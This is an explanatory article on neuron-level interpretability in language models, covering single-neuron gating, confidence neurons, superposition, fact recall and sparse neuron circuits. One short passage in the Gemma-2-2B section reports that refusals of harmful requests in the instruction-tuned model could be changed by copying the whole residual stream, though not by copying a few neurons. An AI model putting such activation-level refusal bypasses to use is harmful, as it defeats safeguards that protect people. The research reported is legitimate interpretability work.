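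This is input-dependent gating, but it requires both a neuron and an attention head. The neuron applies fixed weights to the vector it receives and writes in a fixed direction, while the softmax in the next layer does the multiplying. The neuron mainly controls how much the head contributes. It has little effect on which words the head prefers, except that a changed query may also match some of the other keys better or worse.

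### Neurons that regulate confidence

Another unusual neuron in GPT-2 Medium, number 945 in the last layer, has some of the largest weights in the model. Training penalises large weights, so their size suggests that the neuron is important. But its direct effect on token scores is the most uniform of any neuron in the model, so it barely favours any token over another. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that it works through the final normalisation instead.

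If a neuron writes in a direction that has no direct effect on the token scores, it still makes the stream vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks all the scores. Suppose the useful part of the vector has a length of 3 and gives three tokens scores of 5, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. If the neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles, the total length becomes 5, the scores fall to 3, 1.2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.82, 0.14 and 0.04. The tokens are still in the same order, but the model is less confident. The neuron has raised the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread.

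Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on six such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, NeurIPS 2024). They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's error changed, then repeated the test while keeping the normalisation divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for the six neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

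They also found that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream have almost no influence on the scores, and that the six neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Neurons of the same kind also exist in larger models, including Llama 2 7B.

One of the six is neuron 2123, Balogh's supposed exception handler. Stolfo and colleagues counted both increases and decreases in error, which can cancel out in perplexity. This may be why Balogh found almost no effect when he removed the neuron.

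The strongest single-neuron result comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of ordinary text, which makes the second half easy to predict. During the repetition, they stopped the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer from rising above its average for the first half. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the model's error when the model is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

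Neuron 2378 receives the information that the text is repeating from attention heads. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, and the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level before the repetition. They used randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a control. As with neuron 3594, the multiplication happens outside the neuron. Neuron 2378 strongly affects the model's confidence but has very little effect on which token the model ranks as most likely.

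### Why no neuron computes "greater than"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the difference between two scores, and a single neuron can have a large effect on that difference. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that involves more than two scores. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

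On 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid years by 81.7 percentage points on average. The probabilities also rose sharply just after the start year, whatever the start year was.

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used a second set of sentences in which the start year always ended in 01. A component that receives this version will promote years above 01 instead of years above 32. They sent the altered version along chosen paths only, for example from one MLP layer directly to the final scores. They found a circuit of about seven attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and four MLP layers, which do most of the comparing.

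When the whole circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the margin was still 72.7 points, so the circuit is mostly sufficient. Swapping the two inputs lowered the margin to −36.6 points, so the circuit is also necessary.

Hanna and colleagues then altered the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10, one at a time. Most had almost no effect. Each of the most important neurons they examined raised or lowered the scores of certain years depending on the start year, but none performed the comparison alone. Adding up the contributions of the ten most important neurons gave an imperfect version of the comparison, and including more neurons made the cut-off sharper.

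The reason is the fixed output direction. If a(Y) is a neuron's activation for start year Y, the neuron changes the score of end year y by

a(Y) · d(y)

where d(y) depends only on the neuron's output direction and the vector for y. A different start year can make the whole pattern larger or smaller, or reverse it, but can't change its shape. Three possible end years are enough to show the problem.

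| Start year | Ideal score for 10 | Ideal score for 40 | Ideal score for 80 | Rise from 10 to 40 | Rise from 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The whole rise should come between 10 and 40 for start year 20, and between 40 and 80 for start year 60. But the ratio between a neuron's two rises is the same for every start year, so one neuron can't produce both rows. It could favour later years in general, which would always rank valid years above invalid ones, but it couldn't produce a cut-off that moves with the start year.

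Two neurons can produce both steps if one writes the pattern (0, 1, 1) and activates for start year 20, and the other writes (0, 0, 1) and activates for 60. By the same reasoning, a perfectly clean step at each of the 97 start years in the study would require at least 97 neurons, because each step is in a different place and no combination of the others can produce it. Ten neurons therefore can't produce them all perfectly. GPT-2's actual cut-offs are less clean, so fewer than 97 neurons can approximate them.

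This limit on a neuron's output resembles the limit on an ungated neuron's inputs, which it combines in fixed proportions. It also applies to gated neurons, since they too have only one output direction. The limit concerns a neuron's direct effect on the scores. A neuron could represent the start year by how strongly it activates, but later neurons would have to turn that activation into a cut-off.

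### Rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, altered neurons one at a time in the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, but drew their conclusions about a group of neurons. They replaced each neuron's activation with the average and measured the change in error on rare tokens, using about 25,000 tokens of web text. They defined rare tokens as those in the lowest 15 per cent by frequency, excluding the very rarest.

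For rare tokens, but not for common ones, about 1 per cent of the neurons had a larger effect than expected from the smooth decline across the other influential neurons. Some of these may be the confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described. A model usually gives a rare token a low probability, so its error on that token depends heavily on how widely it spreads its probability.

Liu and colleagues describe the rare-token neurons as coordinated but not clustered. To measure coordination, they counted how many independent patterns account for 95 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activations. If every neuron varied independently, there would be nearly as many patterns as neurons. The ratio of patterns to neurons was 0.72 to 0.81 for the rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random groups. The rare-token neurons therefore overlap somewhat more than random ones, but most of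 their variation is still separate.

The evidence against clustering is weaker. Liu and colleagues linked neurons with related activations into a network and measured how clearly it divided into communities. The scores were 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. They concluded that the neurons are not clustered because only one of the five differences was statistically significant. But the rare-token neurons scored higher in all five comparisons, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5, which looks more like moderate clustering than none. They also call clustering "spatial" organisation, although neurons in an MLP layer have no positions and their numbering is arbitrary.

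### Neurons that predict errors

Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, or give a confident but false answer. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether such neurons also predict hallucination on other subjects. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of question: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and flaws in computer code.

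For each kind, they recorded every neuron's activation, multiplied by the length of its output direction, on 1,000 questions. They then trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons. Its average AUC was 0.783 when tested on the same subject and 0.563 on a different subject, where 0.5 is guessing. Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUC of about 0.7 in both directions.

Some classifiers did worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons play opposite roles in different subjects. But the explanation may be simpler. In several of these datasets, a "hallucination" is just a wrong choice from a short list. If a model wrongly answers "vulnerable" more often than "safe", neurons that promote "vulnerable" will predict errors on the code questions but could easily mislead the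 classifier on other subjects. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 questions.

The choice of neurons is partly arbitrary even within one subject. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, the two versions shared only about 47 per cent of all the neurons that either used.

In three of the models, they also multiplied the activations of the neurons in the sets by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 new questions per subject. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate of hallucination by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling them had a similarly small effect, and altering random neurons had practically none. So these neurons help to predict errors, but altering them doesn't noticeably cause or prevent errors. Gao and colleagues did report an effect from altering such neurons, but they measured how readily a model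 complies with a request rather than how accurate its answers are.

### Arithmetic in three notations

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found much better transfer for arithmetic. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each notation and operation, they ranked neurons by how much patching each one changed the probability of the correct answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three notations. In the largest model (8 billion parameters), they considered only layers 16 and above.

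Naganna and colleagues then tested the shared neurons as a set. When the set included roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, replacing the activations of all other neurons in those layers with averages left addition and subtraction almost intact. Replacing only the shared neurons' activations severely damaged performance, while replacing those of the same number of random neurons had little effect. They call the set both sufficient and necessary, but they left the attention heads and all the earlier layers unchanged, so the set is sufficient only after other parts of the model have processed the problem and brought the numbers to the final position.

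Another experiment used calculations that the model solved in one notation but got wrong in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the late neurons encode an answer in much the same way in all three notations, but it doesn't show where the failure begins. If an early layer encoded a word problem incorrectly, these neurons would also have the wrong activations, and replacing them with the right ones from the other run would supply that run's answer.

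Neurons in the shared set also don't always keep the same role. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron by the patterns it responds to, such as results in a certain range or numbers with a certain remainder. On average, 30.6 per cent of neurons had exactly the same labels in all three notations, although the labels overlapped far more than expected by chance.

### Small sets in Gemma-2-2B

Experiments with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with gated neurons, looked for the smallest set that could change a prediction. An exploratory project of about 20 hours compared pairs of prompts, such as one that leads to "Austin" and one that leads to "Sacramento". It ranked the model's 239,616 neurons by the product

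(difference in activation between the prompts) × (sensitivity of the answer's score to that activation)

which estimates how much each neuron would change the score if one copied its activation from one prompt to the other.

Copying neuron 270 in layer 19 raised the score of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from nearly zero to 15.4 per cent. This is a large effect for one neuron, but "Sacramento" still wasn't the top answer. Copying sets of neurons changed the top answer in 75 per cent of runs, sometimes with only five neurons from the later layers. In one test, copying the 100 highest-ranked neurons raised the target score by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for 100 random neurons.

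The random neurons are a weak control, because the ranking selects the neurons expected to have the largest effect on that score. Suppose the effects of all 239,616 neurons followed a bell curve around zero, with no special neurons. The top 100 would still average about 3.6 standard deviations each, and together they would have about 36 times the typical effect of 100 random neurons. The large difference therefore shows that the ranking works, but it is weaker evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. Testing the same neurons on new prompts about other cities would better show whether they have a stable role.

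The method worked less well on refusals. In the version of Gemma that Google trained to follow instructions, copying the highest-ranked neurons moved the scores by 5 to 7, but the model still refused harmful requests. Changing its response required copying the whole residual stream at every layer and every position in the prompt.

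## Single neurons and distributed representation

In several of these experiments, a set of neurons changed a prediction that no single neuron could change. One explanation is much older than transformers. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, start from the simplest way for a network to represent a set of things, a local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things.

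Suppose a layer has ten neurons that are either on or off. With one neuron per thing, it can represent ten things. If it uses a different pattern of three active neurons for each thing, it can represent 120. But the patterns can be ambiguous when two things are present at once. If neurons 1 to 6 are on, the two things could be 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, or 1-2-4 and 3-5-6, or any of eight other pairs.

The chapter appeared in a two-volume work by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) and their research group. Interpretability researchers still cite another chapter in that work, by Smolensky (1986), for the point that a network's concepts need not correspond to individual neurons.

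### Three features on two neurons

The modern form of the idea is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as being about baseball, and the network represents it as a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values f into a shorter vector x and then recover it:

x = W f,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

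Suppose three features, A, B and C, share two neurons. Let b be zero, and let the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
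| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference, which arises because the directions are not at right angles. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and that feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel and none is recovered.

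Whether sharing neurons reduces error depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently active with probability p, sharing gives an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving A and B a neuron each and always returning 0 for C gives an average error of p. At p = 0.5, sharing is slightly worse (0.56 against 0.5). At p = 0.01, its error is about 66 times smaller.

The trained networks behaved similarly. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Some networks in the study also gave single features their own neurons, so superposition doesn't rule out neurons with one clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues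 caution that it is "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a measure of sharing that adds up the squares of all the entries in W and divides by the number of neurons. For the triangle, this gives 3/2, or 1.5 features per neuron. Real layers could in principle have far higher values, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

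Storing features is easier than using them, though. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. For some families of logical tasks, a network also needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

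### What one activation leaves open

In the triangle, an activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean B or C. An activation of 0.5 could mean A with B, A with C, or A alone at half strength. Neuron 2's activation distinguishes the possibilities in each case. A polysemantic neuron's activation is ambiguous in the same way, because several features may have contributed to that one number.

Superposition therefore predicts that a single neuron's activation ranges for different categories will overlap, even in a layer that separates the categories perfectly. Suppose cities add 2 to a neuron's weighted sum and months add 1, and that 100 other active features each add or subtract 0.1 at random. The other features produce a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, so cities and months are only one standard deviation apart and overlap heavily. If a later neuron adds up 100 such neurons, each with independent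 interference from other features, the gap between cities and months grows to 100 but the standard deviation grows only to 10, so the categories are ten standard deviations apart.

The overlap that Pichat and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL is evidence against separate ranges in single neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons are useless for telling categories apart.

Where separate ranges do occur, they may not need their own mechanism either, because they appear whenever two categories contribute different amounts to a unit and interference is small. This could explain the ranges that Haider and colleagues found in text classifiers. Their units were components of the residual stream, which lacks what *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a privileged basis. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with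 individual neurons. Nothing comparable favors the components of the residual stream, so one could rotate all its directions, adjust the weights that read and write them, and have essentially the same model.

Rotating the triangle can change how well neuron 1 separates two features. Before the rotation, neuron 1 has the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for A, B and C, so B and C are indistinguishable in it. Turning all three directions by 90 degrees changes the values to 0, −0.87 and 0.87. B and C are now the furthest apart, but the network still recovers exactly the same features.

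MLP neurons with GELU can't take strongly negative values, but two of them can still represent three features with positive patterns such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third feature then looks the same as the first two active together.

### Athletes and their sports

A neuron that computes a logical AND, such as ReLU(a + b − 1) for binary inputs a and b, is well suited to recalling a fact about a person, because the first and last names are both needed to identify them. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model shouldn't attribute this to "Michael Duncan" as well. A linear function of the two names can't give high values to both players without also giving one to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, since its values for each pair have the same total.

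In a series of posts called *Fact Finding*, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated how a pretrained language model does this. The team reduced the task to five MLP layers (2 to 6). The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the surname and a vector for the first name, which earlier attention heads have copied to the surname's position. Their output indicates whether the athlete plays American football, baseball or basketball. This reduced model was 86 per cent accurate on a filtered list of athletes whose first name and surname are one token each.

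If every athlete had a separate neuron, the model would not be using superposition. The team therefore tested a looser hypothesis, in which many neurons each compute an AND directly from the two names for some subset of athletes and write everything the model knows about those athletes. All three predictions of this hypothesis failed.

If every neuron works directly from the names, the five layers should not depend on one another. The team replaced what one layer passes to another with its average, and performance dropped significantly, especially when they replaced what layer 2 passes on. This result alone isn't decisive, because layer 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might be tuned to the doubled version.

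The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. They ablated each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and measured the effect on nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact was nearly unrelated to its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between effects on the years in which he joined the NBA and played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

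The most direct test measured where the AND arises. For any quantity E, the team calculated

E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

which is 1 for an AND, 0 for anything linear in the two names, and −1 for an OR. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 2 for Michael Jordan, 0 for Michael Smith, 0 for Keith Jordan and −1 for Keith Smith. The formula gives 2 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the sum already contains some of the interaction. After ReLU, the last value becomes 0 and the formula gives 2. The neuron's own nonlinearity has supplied half of the total.

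A neuron that computes the AND from the raw names should supply all of the interaction between them. Among neurons with a direct effect on an attention head that later retrieves the sport, the median share was about 23 per cent, so for a typical neuron most of the interaction was already in its input.

The measure can count a neuron as computing an AND even when one input alone activates it. If the first name has a strength of 2 and the last name a strength of 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) returns 2 for both names, 1 for the first name alone and 0 otherwise. The measure's formula still gives 1, although the neuron activates for everyone called Michael. But a neuron that only amplifies an earlier layer's output will fail the test, no matter how well earlier neurons computed the AND. The team acknowledges making many subjective choices in the design but reports that the result was robust to them.

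### The baseball neuron and what stayed unexplained

The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 activates more for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUC of 0.893. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, lowering the typical probability of the right answer from 0.85 to 0.75. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The larger increase from zeroing illustrates how a replacement value can itself add to the loss, as Li and Janson warned.

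This neuron partly amplifies a signal that earlier layers have already computed, since its input and output directions have a cosine of 0.456. But removing the output direction and two other baseball-related directions from its input weights lowered the AUC only to 0.83, so the neuron does more than amplify. It also isn't specific to baseball, since on Wikipedia text it activated for "External" in "External Links" and for "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

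A baseball neuron that took the raw names as input would have the same problem as with Michael Duncan, because it would also fire for some names made by mixing those of two players. Suppose the neuron adds a contribution from the first name to one from the surname, and the sums for two baseball players both exceed its threshold. Together the two sums exceed twice the threshold. Swapping the surnames doesn't change that total, so at least one of the mixed names must also exceed the threshold. The team's second hypothesis was that early layers prevent this by scrambling each full name into a nearly unique pattern (a "hash"), which later neurons can use to look up the sport.

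The evidence for this was mixed. Scrambling would remove the linear structure of the summed names, and most of the five layers' outputs were 60 to 70 per cent of the way to losing it. But pure scrambling would treat all names alike, and the layers produced larger outputs for known athletes than for unknown combinations of names. A simple classifier also became better at reading the sport from the residual stream fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step at layer 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, the classifier should have done no better than chance until the lookup began.

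The team concluded that it had mostly failed to work out the mechanism. It showed that single neurons don't each compute the AND and that information about the sport builds up over several layers, but it couldn't identify which combinations of neurons are responsible.

### Making neurons compete

If sharing makes neurons hard to understand, one remedy is to train models that share less. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function that makes all the neurons in a layer compete:

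SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If four neurons have weighted sums of (4, 1, 4, 1), these become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A pattern spread evenly over the four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one concentrated in a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes. As in Schug's design, the competition is between neurons, not among the inputs of any one neuron.

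The competition made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the performance but undid much of SoLU's effect. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and normalisation cancels any factor that all the values share. For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), but normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so a weak, spread-out pattern reaches the next layer at the same size as a strong one.

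To see whether the neurons had become easier to understand, the researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most and checked whether one rule explained at least 80 per cent of them. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. They tested 60 neurons from each model, so the smaller rise amounts to five neurons and could easily be chance.

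The researchers later became more pessimistic about this test because a neuron's strong activations are a poor guide to its weak ones. One of them had already examined about a thousand activations of a neuron for "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words. So SoLU may have given some features their own neurons and hidden others in small activations.

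Elhage and colleagues took the episode as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when neurons couldn't share features and recovered when they could. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The normalisation step was added to help training in other ways, which may also have contributed to the recovery.

### Two hundred neurons for one verb

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for using neurons as units of analysis. It compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for undoing superposition.

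A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model and computes a much longer list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, one per feature, each multiplied by its activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. The rebuilding is never perfect, so researchers have to keep track of an error term. Each feature is itself an ungated unit, so it may have a clearer meaning than a neuron, but it can't reweight its own inputs either.

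Arora's team worked with Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should prefer "have" to "has". The score m is the lead of the correct verb form over the wrong one. A circuit is the set of components that the researchers leave intact while they replace the rest of the same kind with their averages. They judged circuits by two ratios:

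faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

completeness = (m with only the circuit replaced − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

Suppose the correct verb leads by 5 in the full model and by 1 when every neuron is set to its average activation. If the lead is 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If it is 1.2 with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because averaging its neurons lowers the lead as much as averaging all the neurons in the model.

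About 200 neurons, less than 0.05 per cent of the model's 458,752, came close to perfect on both, averaged over four sentence patterns. The study counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two components. The researchers chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, so the result isn't just due to fitting the examples.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders

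Earlier studies had found that circuits of neurons needed far more components than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of baseline. Those studies used the components of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, which the layer multiplies by its output directions to produce that output. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

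Keeping one neuron's contribution takes a single activation, but it could take thousands of the layer's output components, because a neuron changes nearly all 4,096 of them. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output direction of (1, −1, 0.5, …) adds (2, −2, 1, …) to the output. Each output component also contains contributions from the layer's other 14,335 neurons. The output has no privileged basis, so one wouldn't expect its components to be good units.

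The rest of the gap came from the method used to rank components. Integrated gradients, the common method, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in an altered sentence ("The parent") to its value in the original, and averages the slope of the score over those steps. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder feature circuits. The gap closed with RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the sigmoid inside each gate at their values for the current sentence, and then computes only one slope. The measured size of a circuit therefore depends partly on how well researchers can find it.

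RelP also needs a rule for assigning credit within Llama's gated neurons, which multiply a gate by another factor. If each factor got credit for the whole product, the total would be twice as large as it should be, so RelP halves the credit for each. This is reasonable for finding important neurons, but it doesn't show which of the two factors did the selecting.

### A small set is not a single neuron

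These two hundred neurons are a small set, but they produced the right verb jointly and relied heavily on the rest of the model. The researchers left all the attention heads intact, so the heads could still carry information about the subject to the verb's position. Like the shared arithmetic neurons that Naganna and colleagues found, the set is sufficient only inside a working model.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. When the researchers removed connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. On average, each neuron therefore sent output to about 100 others and received input from about 100.

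The task is also easy to do with few neurons because it has only two possible answers, singular and plural. The greater-than task needed many neurons because its cut-off varies, and identifying the athletes' sports depends on hundreds of separate combinations of names.

One neuron has a more prominent role in a second experiment. Arora's team asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group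 made the model name the capital of a different state.

The most influential neuron in the capital group was neuron 8079 in layer 23. Changing its activation alone flipped the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of a set of 50 such questions. This is a large causal effect for one neuron, and it's easy to describe. The neuron influences whether the model goes from the state to its capital, but it doesn't determine which capital the model gives. Other neurons and attention heads supply the state and the city.

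### Groups that share neurons

If concepts are patterns over neurons, one can look for the patterns directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put an MLP layer's activations on many tokens into a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z is a group of weighted neurons, and Y gives the strength of each group on each token. The strengths can't be negative, so groups can only add to one another. The method also keeps only the largest weights in each group, which makes the groups small by construction.

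Suppose three neurons have activations (2, 1, 0) for Monday and (2, 0, 1) for Sunday. The first neuron's activation is the same for both days, but the other two distinguish them, so no neuron needs a separate activation range for each day.

Similarly, in GPT-2 models, the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week shared a core set, and each group also had neurons that the others lacked. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified each set. The core neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Thursday's own neurons raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed those of the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6. Tuesday's own neurons mostly lowered the scores of the other days, by 2.2 to 3.3, and raised that of "Tuesday" by only 0.5.

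This shows how neurons with broad and narrow roles can combine to pick out one category, but the core neurons might still activate in different ranges for different days. To find the shared neurons, Shafran and colleagues marked each neuron as either in or out of a group instead of using its weight, which discards any difference in how strongly a core neuron activates for Monday and for Sunday. The original weights in Z could show whether such differences exist.

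Amplifying a group also steered the model's text towards the intended concept. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, this worked better than amplifying autoencoder features, and often at least as well as a method that starts from labelled examples. A language model scored the text, though its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 50. The researchers used at most 400 groups per layer, so it isn't known whether the method would scale to the many thousands of features that autoencoders can learn.

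### A vector space for one neuron

In their May 2025 paper on polysemy, Pichat and colleagues modeled a single neuron as a space with several categories as its axes. Each axis stands for the core-tokens that the neuron shares with one of its ten most strongly connected precursors, and a token's coordinate on that axis is its average embedding similarity to those shared tokens.

The paper predicts that tokens with higher activations have higher coordinates on all the axes at once, because they lie where the categories intersect. For 614 neurons in the second MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, the researchers compared each neuron's ten core-tokens with the highest activations and the ten with the lowest. The top tokens had higher average coordinates in 78 per cent of neurons. The difference averaged 0.027 and was statistically significant in 23 per cent of individual neurons. The reported effect size means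 a random top token has a higher average coordinate than a random bottom token about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Much of this difference could come from how the coordinates are defined. The shared tokens that define an axis are themselves core-tokens of the neuron, so a token may be compared with itself, giving a similarity of 1. Suppose a neuron has five axes with ten shared tokens each, and the usual similarity is 0.37. Belonging to one of the five sets of shared tokens then raises a token's average coordinate by 0.013. If the top tokens belonged to two more sets than the bottom tokens, their average coordinate would be 0.025 higher, which is nearly the whole difference. The group's earlier work on phasing suggests that top tokens do belong to more sets. Leaving out each token's similarity to itself would be an easy correction.

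The correlations between activation and coordinates, 0.78 to 0.85, look much stronger because they come from averaging 612 neurons at each rank, which removes most of the noise, as in the group's study of three factors.

A further analysis casts doubt on whether the space has several dimensions. For neurons with four axes, 93.5 per cent of the variation in the averaged coordinates lay along a single direction, along which all four coordinates rise together. Averaging over neurons probably exaggerates this, although the researchers saw a similar pattern in individual examples. If a token close to one category is almost always close to the others, the data mostly repeat the earlier finding that a neuron's top core-tokens are slightly more alike.

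### Different levels and real conflicts

Pichat and colleagues present their proposal as an alternative view that doesn't contradict superposition, and compare the two to the wave and particle descriptions in physics. A simpler explanation is that superposition describes how a layer stores features, while the proposed space describes what one neuron reads from a distributed representation in the layer before, since the axes inside the neuron come from the activations of several other neurons. Both could therefore be true of the same neuron.

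However, the neuron outputs only one number. If it adds two categories with equal weights, the coordinates (4, 0) and (2, 2) both give 4. Later layers would need other neurons to tell the two cases apart, so the representation would again be distributed.

Pichat's account conflicts with a distributed account over which activations matter. Pichat holds that a neuron isolates a uniform group of tokens at the top of its activation range, and that the next layer builds new categories from that group. In the distributed account, later neurons add up many activations, so moderate ones can matter just as much, and they are far more common. One could test this by replacing only a neuron's highest activations with their average, then only its moderate ones, and comparing the effects on the next layer and on the model's predictions. If the moderate activations carried most of the usable information,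 there would be no special reason to treat the tokens at the top of the range as what the neuron selects.

The small circuits that Arora's team found are also consistent with superposition. A circuit's size is the number of neurons one task needs, whereas superposition concerns how many features one neuron serves, so every circuit could be small even if most neurons were polysemantic. For example, if Llama 3.1 8B had 10,000 abilities and each used 200 of its 458,752 neurons, each neuron would serve between four and five abilities on average.

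Arora and colleagues disagree with much of the field about whether learned features are needed. If neurons give equally small and faithful circuits, an autoencoder requires extra training and adds an error term for little benefit, at least in this kind of analysis. Their results support this for subject-verb agreement in Llama, with further evidence from two Gemma models. But people can't necessarily understand a circuit just because it is small. A neuron that serves five abilities can be an efficient component of each and still have no single meaning, and the researchers themselves say that a reasonably full circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.
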